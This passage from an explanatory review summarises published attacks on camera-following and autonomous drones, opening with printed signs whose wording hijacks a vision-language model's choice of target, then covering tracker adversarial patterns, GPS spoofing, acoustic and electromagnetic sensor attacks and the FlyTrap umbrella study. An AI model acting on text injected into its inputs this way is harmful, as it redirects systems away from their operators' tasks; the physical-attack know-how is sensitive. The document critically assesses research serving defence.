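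The wording of the sign mattered far more than its look. Against GPT-4o, good wording in plain colours succeeded 86.5 per cent of the time, while poor wording in carefully chosen colours never succeeded. This makes the attack much easier than one using an adversarial pattern, which takes a computer and some expertise to produce. However, Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the task and the model's standing instructions. A driver fleeing the police might guess that a drone is looking for him, but he is unlikely to know how the officer phrased the request.

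The test covers only the choice of target in single pictures, not what the drone would do afterwards. A wrong choice at this stage could be worse than a momentary tracking error, because a system that stores the chosen car as its template would keep comparing later frames with the wrong car. The evidence from physical signs comes from a small ground robot. When Burbano and colleagues printed signs telling it to drive on towards an obstacle, GPT-4o did so in 88 to 93 per cent of pictures, up from 4 per cent without a sign. InternVL2.5 did so in 42 to 54 per cent, up from 17. The signs therefore still work when printed and seen through a real camera, though the robot was much closer to them than a drone would usually be.

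Telling the model to ignore all writing would stop the attack, but it would also make the model ignore the markings that distinguish a real patrol car. A safer system would have to weigh the lettering against the car's shape and colour. Burbano and colleagues did not test such a system.

### Who could change the video

The poster, the projector and the sign work from outside the drone. The other attacks on single-object trackers described here need access to the video before the tracker reads it. If the drone does its own processing, the attacker must run software on the aircraft. An attacker who could do that would have easier options, such as replacing the coordinates of the box or sending the drone somewhere else. Altering the frames would leave a normal-looking recording, which might appeal to an intruder trying to avoid notice, but an operator watching the screen would still see the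 box slide off the target. Access to the video is a more plausible assumption for systems that send it elsewhere for processing, because they offer more places to interfere.

The studies are still useful for what they measure, because of their scale and control. Liang and colleagues ran each tracker on 513 video sequences, while Wiyatno and Xu did 98 runs with a real camera. Researchers can replay the same footage with and without an attack to see which errors the tracker would have made anyway, and they can compare many attacks on equal terms. Real flights vary too much for such exact comparisons. The results also give a rough upper limit on how well an attack can work. A tracker that survives an attacker who can change every pixel will probably survive the same kind of attack from a sheet of paper that fills a corner of the picture.

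A low precision score isn't enough to predict what a drone would do. The score counts a box on a bystander and a box on an empty field as the same error, though in the first case the drone might follow a stranger. It also usually comes from a single run through each video, so a tracker that loses its target early and never finds it again fails on nearly every later frame. A commercial drone might stop following long before the video ends. Path-Inversion flattens the tracker's confidence scores, so a drone that checks them might hover rather than chase anything, but nobody has tested this in flight.

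In recorded video, the camera points wherever the original pilot pointed it. If the tracker loses a cyclist, the cyclist stays in the picture and the tracker may find him again by luck. A real drone steered by the wrong box could turn away and lose him for good, so software tests may understate the harm. The flights by Wiyatno and Xu suggest the opposite, because the drone's own movement helped the tracker recover.

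## Experiments on single sensors

An attacker can direct sound, light or radio waves at a drone to make a sensor produce a false reading, which the flight software then acts on. This requires no access to the drone's video or software. Most of these experiments date from 2012 to 2023, and manufacturers have since replaced many of the drones involved. The results show what is physically possible, but a drone bought today may have different sensors or better checks.

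### Sound against gyroscopes

Sound at the resonant frequency of the tiny mass inside a gyroscope can shake the mass as a real rotation would, so the chip registers a turn when there is none.

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) tested 15 gyroscope models from four manufacturers. They held each chip still in an echo-free chamber and played sounds from an ordinary loudspeaker 10 centimetres away, across a wide range of pitches, some too high for people to hear. The sound was about as loud as a hand drill. The readings of a motionless chip should barely change, but in seven models they fluctuated far more than they did in silence, in the worst case 31 times as much.

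The other eight models may still be vulnerable. For five of them, the manufacturer's data sheet lists a resonant frequency, yet Son and colleagues saw no response. They suggest that their test frequencies may have been too far apart.

They then built two drones around two of the vulnerable models and fixed a small speaker 10 centimetres from each drone's gyroscope. The first drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its software corrected each motor's speed according to the gyroscope's reading and its rate of change, without filtering or checking the reading. Once the sound started, the corrections outweighed the pilot's command to climb and drove the motors back and forth between their highest and lowest speeds. In one flight recorded in detail, the drone climbed normally again after the sound stopped.

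The second drone kept flying normally because sound affected only its measurement of turning left and right, which a magnetometer, a sensor that works like a compass, also measured independently. Son and colleagues write that the gyroscopes sensitive to ultrasound were affected only in this way, which would mean that a silent attack could not tip a drone over. However, they list one of those models in their results as affected in all three directions of rotation.

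Putting paper, acrylic, aluminium or foam between the speaker and a gyroscope reduced the fluctuation to about 24, 16 and 60 per cent of its unprotected level in the three directions. In the researchers' simulation of the first drone, the motors swung to their limits only when the fluctuation was at least 37 per cent of the level recorded in flight. A simple cover might therefore have been enough in two of the three directions at that loudness, but a louder source could offset the reduction. Covers also trap heat and can interfere with other sensors.

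To capture a drone or turn its camera, an attacker needs a steady error in the sensor's reading, but aliasing keeps reversing the false rotation. Later researchers found that they could keep the error pointing the same way by reversing the sound wave each time the false rotation was about to reverse. According to Li and colleagues, three attacks after 2015 achieved a steady error, on a toy car, a smartphone and a drone's flight controller. Other attacks only disturbed the reading, including one that shook a camera mount with a laser instead of a speaker. *Sonic Gun to Smart Devices*, a web page for a talk at the 2017 Black Hat security conference, lists video demonstrations on a DJI product, a hoverboard, a virtual-reality headset and an iPhone 7, but videos establish only that an effect can occur, not how often.

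In *Un-Rocking Drones*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), also at KAIST, traced the false signal from the sensor through sampling and filtering to the flight software, and studied how a drone could regain control after such an attack. Their approach matters for drones already in use, because a software update is much cheaper than a new gyroscope.

### False satellite signals

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The civilian GPS signal carries no proof of where it came from, so a receiver may accept a false signal if it has the right form and is strong enough. An attacker can match the real signals closely and then slowly shift the calculated position, so that the receiver detects no break. A cruder method is to drown out the real signals until the receiver loses them and then let it lock onto the false ones when it searches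 again.

A false position makes a hovering drone move in the opposite direction. If false signals place it 5 metres east of where it should be, its software responds as it would to a gust of wind and flies it 5 metres west, even though the motors and flight controller are working correctly.

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a field test of GPS spoofing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, held at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was an unmodified Hornet Mini, a drone about 1.5 metres long and representative of those that police forces used at the time. It hovered about 18 metres above the ground, 620 metres from a transmitter that the University of Texas team had built. The team briefly controlled the drone's movement in all three dimensions, with a safety pilot ready to intervene.

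In the last three captures, false GPS signals forced the drone down. Although the Hornet Mini took its height from an altimeter and ignored GPS height, its software used the GPS measurement of vertical speed to predict height between altimeter readings. When the false signals showed the drone rising, the predicted height rose too, and the drone descended to correct it. A sensor can therefore affect a flight even when the software ignores one of its measurements.

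Shepard and colleagues concluded that a false signal could easily make a drone crash, but that precise control was hard. The attacker has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, because the drone's own position estimate is no longer accurate, and has to predict how the drone will respond. Two years later, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) set out the theory and practice of capturing a drone this way.

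In *Tractor Beam*, Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) criticise the 2014 method because the captured drone kept changing direction and the method ignored fail-safes, the emergency modes that consumer drones switch to when satellite positioning fails. Noh and colleagues wanted guards to be able to lead a hostile drone away from an airport or military base. Jamming makes a drone hover or land, which leaves any explosives it carries inside the protected area.

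They first studied how four consumer drones reacted to losing the satellite signal, and then chose a way to guide each one. They flew three of the models ten times each, with government approval, and filmed the flights from a higher drone to measure the direction of travel. They tested the fourth only in simulation. The last column of the table shows how far off course the largest error in direction would put a drone led 100 metres away.

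| Drone | Behaviour after losing satellite positioning | Tests | Largest error in direction | Sideways miss after 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovers, then uses satellites again when a signal returns | 10 flights | About 19° | 33 m |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Same | 10 flights | Under 3° | Under 5 m |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers, then resumes its route | 10 flights | 10° | 17 m |
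| 3DR Solo | Hovers without satellites until the pilot acts | 15 simulated starts | Under 9° | Under 16 m |

The two DJI drones moved against the false drift, as the Hornet Mini had. The Bebop 2 needed a different approach, because it always flew from its calculated position towards the next point on its route. When the false signals placed it 20 metres south of that point, it flew north, wherever it really was. The Solo was the hardest case because it stopped using satellites once it lost the signal. The attacker therefore had to take over without interruption, which requires more expensive equipment. The simulation assumed that this step had worked, so the Solo result is weaker than the other three.

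Noh and colleagues captured the Phantom 4, the newer of the two DJI models, more accurately than any other drone. They think its extra cameras and ultrasonic sensors steadied its flight. If so, sensors that make a drone fly better also make it easier to lead away with a false position. But the Phantom 4 also used GLONASS, the Russian satellite system, and kept receiving it when the researchers sent false GPS signals, so they had to interfere with GLONASS as well before the attack worked.

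In all of these tests the drone was hovering or flying a planned route. In an earlier experiment that Noh and colleagues describe, from 2016, a researcher named Luo put a DJI Phantom 3 Advanced into a mode that follows a mobile phone's GPS position. By sending the phone a false GPS signal, he made the drone move without its controller. The signal had to reach the phone but not the drone, because if both received it, their calculated positions would coincide and the drone would stay where it was. This is hard to do outdoors without knowing exactly where the phone is. Following by camera avoids this weakness, though the drone may still use satellite positioning to hover in place when it loses its subject.

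Later tests found the same problem in newer models. Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, sent false signals to popular DJI and Autel drones in a closed chamber and found them vulnerable. To take complete control, they had to keep adjusting the signals as the drone responded, which agrees with what Shepard and colleagues concluded ten years earlier. Success may also depend on where and how the test takes place. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) identifies conditions common to earlier attacks and reports tests on consumer receivers and a commercial drone under a range of other conditions.

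A drone can look for fake satellite signals by checking satellite readings against its motion sensors, or by watching for signals that are suspiciously strong. But tall buildings also distort satellite signals, so a strict check often raises false alarms in cities. A receiver with several antennas could tell which direction a signal came from, but Noh and colleagues consider consumer drones too small to carry antennas far enough apart. Shepard and colleagues recommended adding a cryptographic signature to civilian signals, which an attacker could not forge. Satellite operators would have to do most of the work, and drones would need receivers that check the signature.

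### Light against stereo cameras

Many drones avoid obstacles with stereo cameras, which are pairs of cameras mounted side by side. The software finds the same object in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. A nearby object shifts more than a distant one, just as a finger held close to the face seems to jump when you close one eye and then the other. The distance is

z = f · b / s

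where z is the distance to the object, f the focal length in pixels, b the gap between the cameras, and s the shift in pixels. If the focal length is 500 pixels and the gap is 10 centimetres, an object 10 metres away shifts by 5 pixels and one half a metre away shifts by 100.

The formula works only if the software pairs up the right points. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) shone two projectors at the cameras to make it pair the wrong ones. Each camera recorded two bright spots, but the brighter one came from a different projector in each. The software matched the brighter spot in one image with the brighter spot in the other, as if they were the same object. In the example above, a pairing that gives a shift of 100 pixels instead of 5 would make lights 10 metres away look like an obstacle half a metre away. A second version used the faint green spots that strong light creates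 inside a lens. Anti-reflective coatings remove most stray reflections but not these spots.

The researchers tested two stereo cameras sold for robots and drones, the ZED and the Intel RealSense D415, and one complete drone, the DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2. They had no access to the drone's pictures or software. The attacks worked from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day, and produced false obstacles that appeared to be between half a metre and 16 metres away. In one daytime test, projectors 7 metres from the flying DJI drone made it detect a false obstacle half a metre away.

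The false obstacles made the drone stop suddenly or drift a long way. Zhou and colleagues also describe a more dangerous aim, to change the apparent distance of a real obstacle such as a tree so that the drone hits it, but the flight results they highlight are the less severe stops and drift.

They assumed that a person was flying the drone and that its obstacle avoidance overrode the pilot's commands. A drone following someone would probably respond in much the same way, as long as obstacle avoidance also overrides tracking. The person being followed is well placed to try this because the drone usually faces them and keeps a steady distance. A bystander would have to aim at two small lenses on a moving aircraft, probably from the side.

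A lidar sensor would avoid this error because it measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses instead of matching two pictures. It helps only if it covers the direction of the false obstacle and the software gives its reading priority when it conflicts with the cameras. Zhou and colleagues report that their attack worked on the Phantom 4 Pro V2 even though the drone combines several sensors.

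### False movement of the ground

A drone close to the ground can hold its position by using a downward-facing camera to track how the texture of the ground moves through the picture, which engineers call optical flow. At height h and sideways speed v, the ground moves through the picture at f · v / h pixels a second, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, so software can calculate the speed from the optical flow and the height.

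Davidson and others (2016) attacked a drone's optical flow sensor, which estimates movement from pictures of the ground, by giving it false ground texture. The pictures show only the relative movement between the drone and the surface below. If the texture below a hovering drone slides east at half a metre a second, the pictures look the same as if the drone were drifting west over still ground. The drone flies east to correct the drift, and the texture stops moving in the pictures only when the drone is travelling east at the same speed. The attacker can therefore lead the drone by moving the texture.

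Motion sensors offer a partial check, because a real drift begins with an acceleration that they should register. But a very gentle drift may involve too little acceleration to measure, so an attacker who starts slowly could pass the check. Comparing the speed with satellite positioning would be more reliable outdoors, but there is usually no satellite signal indoors, where drones depend most on optical flow.

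An attack on another sensor can create the same dependence. When Noh and colleagues sent false GPS signals to the Phantom 4, it first switched to a mode that used its optical sensors. They did not try disturbing both GPS and the optical sensors, which would leave the drone with few ways to tell whether it was moving.

The attack gets harder as the drone flies higher. A downward camera with a 60-degree field of view sees a strip of ground about 2.3 metres wide from 2 metres up, and about 23 metres wide from 20 metres. If the false texture has to fill most of the picture, it would need a hundred times the area at the greater height, and a projector would need a hundred times the light to make it equally bright. The attack is therefore a much greater threat to a drone that is indoors or landing than to one following someone across a field.

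### Electromagnetic interference inside the drone

A sensor sends its readings to the flight computer as changing voltages in a wire or circuit track. A strong radio wave creates small voltages in any conductor, so it can alter a correct reading on its way to the computer. Jang and others (2023) studied this kind of interference inside drones.

Son and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used the general method on a heart implant. Kune and others directed interference at the wire between the implant's sensor and the circuit that converts its signal to numbers. The false signal could make the implant stop pacing the heart or deliver a shock.

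In that implant, the interference added voltage to an analogue signal, in which a small extra voltage causes a small error. Many drone gyroscopes instead send their readings as binary digits, which small extra voltages do not change. But interference strong enough to flip a digit can cause a very large error. The flight software that Son and colleagues examined received each gyroscope reading as 16 binary digits. Flipping the last digit changes the reading by one step out of 65,536, while flipping the first changes it by half the scale.

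Interference in the wiring requires different defences from sound. Foam around a gyroscope does not block radio waves, and a chip that resists sound still leaves the wiring exposed. Metal shielding and shorter connections reduce the voltage that reaches the circuit. The sensor could also attach a check number to each reading so that the flight computer could recognise and discard corrupted ones. That would prevent the drone from acting on false data, but if it had to discard every reading, it could stay level only briefly.

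### Why most sensor attacks need to be close

Each time the distance from the attacker doubles, the pressure of a sound wave halves, and the brightness of a beam of light and the power of a radio signal fall to a quarter. At the sensor, a sound must still be strong enough to shake the gyroscope's mass, and a projector's light must stand out against daylight, which probably explains why the range of *DoubleStar* nearly halves by day.

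Satellite positioning is the exception because the genuine signal is extremely weak. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres above the Earth, so a modest transmitter on the ground can produce a stronger signal than theirs even at a considerable distance. Shepard and colleagues therefore didn't need unusual power to reach a drone 620 metres away, but they did need very precise timing.

The table compares the main trials with sound, satellite signals and light.

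| Sensor | Trial | Range shown | Equipment | Result | Tested in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope | Son and colleagues | 10 cm | Small speaker fixed to the drone | One of two drones crashed in 20 of 20 trials | Yes |
| Satellite receiver | Shepard and colleagues | 620 m | Purpose-built transmitter | Short-term control, including forced descent | Yes |
| Satellite receiver | Noh and colleagues | Not stated | Transmitter run from a laptop, plus interference with GLONASS for one model | Three models led in a chosen direction, 10 flights each | Yes; a fourth model in simulation |
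| Stereo cameras | Zhou and colleagues | 15 m at night, 8 m by day | Two projectors | False obstacles; one drone stopped or drifted | Yes |

Son and colleagues did not test longer distances because they found it hard to aim at a flying drone, and a longer arm for the speaker would have unbalanced the drone. They calculated that their speaker would work from about 17 centimetres, and that a long-range loudspeaker built for speech and warning tones would work from about 38 metres. The second figure is probably too high. It assumes that the loudspeaker reaches its rated loudness at the pitch to which the gyroscope responds, but a loudspeaker designed for speech may be much quieter at that pitch. It also ignores the sound that air absorbs, which increases with pitch, and any protection from the drone's casing.

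Zhou and colleagues put the range of earlier ultrasound attacks on drones at around 10 centimetres, and they cite another attack that controlled a drone indoors from no more than 3 metres. Drones follow people from farther away, usually up to 20 metres for consumer models according to Xie and colleagues. A drone 12 metres away in daylight would be beyond the reach of the two projectors, but distance pulling could bring it within their daytime range by halving the distance. A drone that stays 18 metres up, as Skydio's Follow mode requires, would remain out of their range even at night.

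An attacker who can reach the drone before it takes off doesn't face this limit. Li and colleagues consider attaching a small sound source to the aircraft the most reliable way to disturb a camera mount in flight, and suggest that someone posing as a maintenance technician could do it. That is plausible for a drone kept in a shared depot with many contractors, but a person being followed by a stranger's drone has no opportunity to attach anything to it.

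## A printed pattern, tested from software to commercial drones

Sound and projected light disturb a drone only within a few metres, so an attacker using them must first draw the drone closer. Xie and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, did this with a patterned umbrella. They tested it on recorded video, with printed umbrellas in front of a camera, on a drone they had built, and on three commercial drones. They presented the results in February 2026 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in San Diego. In their 2026 article *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, they explained that they named the attack after the Venus flytrap, which also draws its prey in.

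### Why the attack uses an umbrella

The person being followed opens the umbrella and points it at the drone. The pattern makes the tracker place its box, with high confidence, around a small part of the umbrella instead of the person. The drone flies forward under the box-size rule, although the person has not moved.

Xie and colleagues chose an umbrella because the objects in earlier attacks were hard to use outdoors. A television is awkward to carry, a projector needs a flat surface nearby and the right lighting, and a sheet of letter paper is barely visible from the air. An umbrella is large and fairly flat, needs no power, and can stay folded until it is used. It also covers at least the person's upper body, so little of the person remains visible for the tracker to return to. The researchers regard the umbrella as a convenient way to deliver the pattern, not as their main contribution.

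The attack works only if the person knows that a drone is following and can see where it is. That is likely with consumer drones, which usually follow from within 20 metres. But Xie and colleagues cite a police model with a zoom lens that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away, and a person would not know to open an umbrella against a drone that far away.

### Computing a pattern for a drone that keeps getting nearer

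A computer creates an adversarial pattern by adding a starting image to video frames, running the tracker on them, and measuring how far the resulting box is from the small box the attacker wants. It then changes the image slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. The method is white-box. Xie and colleagues also had the computer favour patterns that raise the tracker's confidence, because a drone ignores low-confidence boxes.

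Xie and colleagues simulated the drone's approach, a step they call progressive distance-pulling, to keep the box shrinking as the drone comes nearer. The computer estimates the drone's distance from the size of the umbrella in a real video frame. It then enlarges the frame in stages to mimic the approach and draws the umbrella as it would look at each stage. A single pattern has to shrink the box enough at every stage to bring the drone to the next one.

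The formula for "enough" shrinking contains the mix-up between lengths and areas described earlier, so it may have set the required shrinking too low at some stages. This should not have weakened the printed umbrellas that used the progressive design, because for those the researchers had the computer aim for the smallest possible box throughout.

They also varied the simulated brightness, colour and viewing angle so that the pattern would not depend on one exact view. In simulation, the attack lost little effectiveness when the umbrella was turned away from the camera by about 10 degrees or less, and it weakened badly only at around 30 degrees.

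### Scores on recorded video

For the software tests, Xie and colleagues filmed four people from the air on grass, in car parks, on bare ground and on a road. Each person first stood in view normally, then opened an umbrella and pointed it at the drone. The researchers added the pattern to the umbrella digitally. They used 23 videos to compute patterns and 25 others, totalling about 13,600 frames, to test them.

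A frame counts as a success if the box lies entirely within the umbrella, its area is below a chosen fraction of the umbrella's, and the tracker's confidence is above a chosen level. The score is the average success rate as the fraction and the confidence level each range from 0.1 to 0.9.

For example, a frame in which the box covers 30 per cent of the umbrella and the tracker's confidence is 0.65 passes seven of the nine size thresholds and six of the nine confidence thresholds. If the average covers every pairing of the two, the frame passes 42 of 81 tests and scores 52 per cent. Yet a box of that size, on an umbrella as big as the person, would bring the drone in to about 55 per cent of its starting distance. A score near 50 per cent therefore does not mean that the attack fails half the time, and it does not directly measure where a drone would stop.

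The researchers compared their patterns with an umbrella bearing a photo of the person being followed. Anyone could make one without knowing about neural networks, and the photo is a small likeness of the target the tracker is looking for. To make the comparison fair, they searched for the photo size that scored best.

They attacked four trackers. MixFormer is a transformer, and the other three are versions of SiamRPN, a Siamese tracker, each built on a different image-processing network (AlexNet, ResNet or MobileNet). The table gives the scores in per cent.

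| Pattern on the umbrella | MixFormer | SiamRPN (AlexNet) | SiamRPN (ResNet) | SiamRPN (MobileNet) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the target | 46.3 | 37.2 | 24.9 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| Computed, without the progressive design | 42.0 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 32.1 | 33.9 |
| Computed, with the progressive design | 78.7 | 35.6 | 50.8 | 49.1 | 53.6 |

Without the progressive design, the computed patterns did slightly worse on average than the photo. With it, they scored 17.6 points higher. MixFormer accounts for almost half of that gain, and the photo still scored a little higher on the AlexNet version, so the researchers' claim that their pattern consistently beats the photo is not quite right.

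The photo may also have had a harder test than intended. The paper describes each photo as showing the same person and place as the video, but it counts 96 combinations from 16 photos and 6 videos. That count pairs every photo with every video, so in most pairs the photo would show a different person or place from the video.

### New people, new places and other trackers

An attacker usually has to prepare the pattern before knowing where a drone will appear, so Xie and colleagues computed patterns from videos of two people in two places and tested them on videos of other people and places. The scores are percentages averaged over the four trackers.

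| Test videos | Photo of the target | Computed, with the progressive design |
|---|---|---|
| Same people and places | 36.0 | 53.6 |
| New place | 27.3 | 61.8 |
| New person | 15.0 | 56.6 |
| New person and new place | 12.6 | 34.0 |

The computed pattern scored higher in new places than in familiar ones, probably because some videos are easier than others. Each row includes only six or seven videos, so chance in the selection can noticeably affect the scores. Unfamiliar places are unlikely to help the attack. The fall to 34.0 looks more reliable because the score fell for all four trackers, including from 78.7 to 34.1 for MixFormer.

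The relevant row depends on who holds the umbrella. Someone who has a pattern made for their own use can supply videos of themselves, so only the place would be new. The last row would apply to someone who acquires a ready-made umbrella.

The researchers also added the pattern to a video in which a stranger walked close by, and the box stayed on the umbrella. The tracker searches only the area around its last box, so a passer-by enters that area only when very near. By then, the pattern's high confidence score keeps the box in place. This was a single case, and results might differ on a crowded street.

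The attack did much worse when a pattern computed against one tracker was used on another. Patterns with the progressive design scored 4.0 per cent on average in these transfer tests, compared with 13.1 per cent for patterns without it. The best, a pattern computed against MixFormer without the progressive design, averaged 18.2 per cent.

Xie and colleagues attribute this to how the patterns look. Without the progressive design, the generated pattern resembles a standing person, which other trackers may also respond to. The progressive design adds details at several scales that hold the box at close range but exploit peculiarities of one network. An attacker therefore has to choose between a pattern that pulls a known drone very close and one that has some chance of working on an unknown drone.

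### Printed umbrellas in front of a camera

A pattern that works in software could fail in the real world because of the ink, the curve of the fabric or the lighting. To test for this, the researchers had their patterns printed on umbrellas, filmed them with a phone for ten seconds at each of several distances, and ran the trackers on the recordings afterwards. These tests were still open-loop, meaning the tracker's output did not control the camera's movement.

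The patterns still worked when printed on umbrellas. With the progressive design, the box covered a smaller and smaller share of the umbrella as the camera came closer. Without it, the share hardly changed with distance, because the box stayed on the same human-like figure. The umbrellas worked well up to 20 metres away, and some still had an effect at 30 or 40. The phone recorded in much higher resolution than a small drone's tracking camera may use, so the results at longer distances may not hold for a drone.

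### A drone carried by hand

Xie and colleagues then built their own following drone from a standard kit, with a small computer and a camera on board. The operator uses a web page to draw a box around a person, and a detector trained to recognise people adjusts the box to fit. After that the tracker works alone, and the controller steers the drone to keep the box centred and its area constant. Because the detector runs only once, nothing in this system checks later whether the box still contains a whole person.

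In these trials, an experimenter carried the drone along the ground towards the umbrella instead of flying it, both for safety and to measure distances accurately, and stopped when the box had grown back to its original size. The researchers argue that this closely approximates an autonomous flight. It captures the main feature of a closed-loop test, because each step forward changed the camera's next view.

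They started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and counted how often the drone ended within each of three limits. They put the reach of a net gun at 9 metres, the reach of the projector attack on stereo cameras at 6 metres, and a crash at half a metre. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Tracker | Progressive design | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
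| MixFormer | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SiamRPN (ResNet) | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MixFormer | No | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SiamRPN (AlexNet) | No | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SiamRPN (ResNet) | No | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SiamRPN (MobileNet) | No | 100 | 85.7 | 0 |

The figures for 9 metres are weak evidence because some trials began within that distance, before the umbrella opened. If the starting distances were a metre apart, four of the seven were 9 metres or less. The figures for half a metre are much stronger evidence. All 14 trials with the progressive design reached that distance, and none of the 28 trials without it did, so the simulated approach clearly works as the researchers intended.

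The video scores were a poor guide to these trials. The pattern for the AlexNet version of SiamRPN scored only 17.0 per cent on video, yet it brought the drone to within 6 metres every time. The video score averages over strict thresholds that a drone does not need to meet to halve its distance.

The 100 per cent success rate at every distance also depends on favourable conditions. The researchers had full knowledge of the tracker, and they ran the trials with the same person and place that appeared in the videos they used to compute the patterns. They tested the progressive design on the drone with only two of the four trackers, in seven trials each. Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 65 per cent.

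Carrying the drone by hand also made the test easier. A person can walk slowly and stop as soon as the box is the right size, and the camera stays fairly level. A flying drone tips forward to accelerate, shakes in the wind and can overshoot. Wiyatno and Xu's poster attack worked less often once the tracker steered the drone, so this attack would probably work less often in flight too. However, overshooting could help the attack by bringing the drone closer to the umbrella.

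### Three commercial drones

For the final tests, Xie and colleagues bought a DJI Mini 4 Pro, a DJI Neo and a HoverAir X1, and flew each one ten times against the umbrella. They did not know what tracking software the drones ran. The Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. The other two are much smaller and follow from about 2 metres by default.

An observer walked alongside the drone and used markers on the ground to estimate its horizontal distance from the person. The researchers combined this with the drone's altitude using Pythagoras' theorem, so a drone 5 metres up and 6 metres away along the ground was about 7.8 metres from the person (√(5² + 6²)). Reading markers from the side is not very precise, so when a flight ended near one of the limits, the true distance could have been on either side of it.

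The researchers do not give margins of error. The table's 95 per cent intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula, show roughly which true success rates could plausibly have produced each count.

| Drone | Starting distance | Outcome | Flights | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 6 m | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
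| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 0.5 m | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Came within 0.5 m (crash) | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Came within 0.5 m (crash) | 8 of 10 | 49–94% |

The intervals are too wide to rank the Neo and the HoverAir. They also account only for chance, so they understate how much the results might vary with another person, another field or a later software version.

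Only one of the printed umbrellas deceived any of the drones, and it deceived all three. It carried the human-like pattern that had transferred best on video, which was computed against MixFormer without the progressive design. The trials on commercial drones therefore provide no evidence about the progressive design, which Xie and colleagues regarded as a method for trackers whose inner workings are known.

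#### What happened to the Mini 4 Pro

In four of the ten flights, the Mini 4 Pro stayed more than 9 metres away. In three it ended between 6 and 9 metres away, and in three it came closer than 6 metres. If the box had settled on the same figure each time, the drone should have stopped at about the same distance. The spread suggests that the box sometimes settled elsewhere, or that something in DJI's software sometimes stopped the approach early. It is hard to say more without the result of each flight.

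The researchers' best evidence of how the attack works on a product is a recording of the pilot's screen during one flight. DJI's tracking box shrank to a small part of the umbrella, and the drone then moved towards the umbrella. At one point it was 5.3 metres up, flying forward at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5. It flew down along its line of sight instead of holding its altitude, which would have limited how close it could get.

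The researchers also shot a net over the Mini 4 Pro after the umbrella had drawn it in, but only as a demonstration. The 60 per cent is therefore the share of flights in which the drone came within range of a net, not the share that ended in capture. They did not shine projectors at the drone, so the 30 per cent is the share of flights in which it came close enough for someone to try that.

#### What happened to the smaller drones

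Starting distance explains most of the difference between the crashes and the trials on the researchers' own drone, in which patterns without the progressive design never brought it within half a metre. To come that close, a drone that starts 6 metres away has to cut its distance to a twelfth, while one that starts at 2 metres only has to cut it to a quarter.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the two small drones chased the shrunken box at high speed because, unlike the Mini 4 Pro, they do not check the state of tracking. But at 2 metres there is also very little room to brake. They did not fly the Mini 4 Pro from 2 metres, so the trials cannot separate the two explanations.

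"Crash" here means that the drone came within half a metre of the person. In the filmed HoverAir demonstration, the person holding the umbrella used it to hit the drone once the drone was in reach. The researchers report that some flights ended in collisions at speed without the person hitting the drone.

#### Whether the pattern caused it

To rule out an effect of the umbrella itself, Xie and colleagues repeated the test ten times with a plain black one, and none of the drones reacted. They also found that the pattern computed against the MobileNet version of SiamRPN failed on all three drones, although its spread of light and dark was very similar to that of the pattern that worked. These results make it fairly certain that the effect depended on the particular pattern.

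The researchers do not show that computing the pattern was necessary. The pattern that worked looked like a standing person, and they report no flights against an umbrella printed with an ordinary picture of a person. If a photo worked as well, the attack would require no knowledge of neural networks, and a defence aimed at computed patterns would not address it.

Xie and colleagues were also more familiar with the Mini 4 Pro than with the other two drones. They computed the patterns from videos that a Mini 4 Pro had filmed while following people, so the pictures came from the same camera at typical following distances. This gave them no access to DJI's tracker, but an attacker who prepared a pattern with a different camera might do worse.

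### From 100 per cent to 30

Comparing results for the same umbrella on both drones comes closest to isolating the effect of an unfamiliar product. The umbrella's human-like pattern brought the researchers' own drone, which ran the MixFormer tracker, within 6 metres in all seven trials. It brought the Mini 4 Pro that close in three of ten flights. If the two success rates were really equal, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

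Part of the gap comes from the distances. The Mini 4 Pro always started 12 metres away, while most trials with the home-made drone started nearer, one probably at 6 metres. The rest could come from the unknown tracker, from flying instead of walking, or from extra checks in DJI's software. Xie and colleagues changed all of these at once. Flying their own drone from 12 metres would have shown how much of the gap was due to flying, but they do not report such a test.

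They argue that poor transfer should not be a major concern, because an attacker could buy the same model of drone and extract its tracking software, or search for a pattern by trial and error, as *IoU Attack* did with noise. Both are plausible for a well-funded group, but the researchers did neither. An extracted tracker might be out of date after the next software update, and trial and error with a printed object would be slow, because each attempt needs a new print and a new flight.

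Based on these results, an attacker who knows the tracker and has prepared for the location could probably bring a drone like the researchers' own within arm's reach. An attacker who has one of these umbrellas but knows nothing about the drone has a fair chance of pulling in the three models tested. The trials give no success rate for any other model, including all drones built for police work.

A drone might stop if it measured distance by some means other than the box, or if it kept checking that the box contained a whole person. Xie and colleagues also computed patterns designed to get past checks for a whole person, with some success.

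### Whether people notice the umbrella

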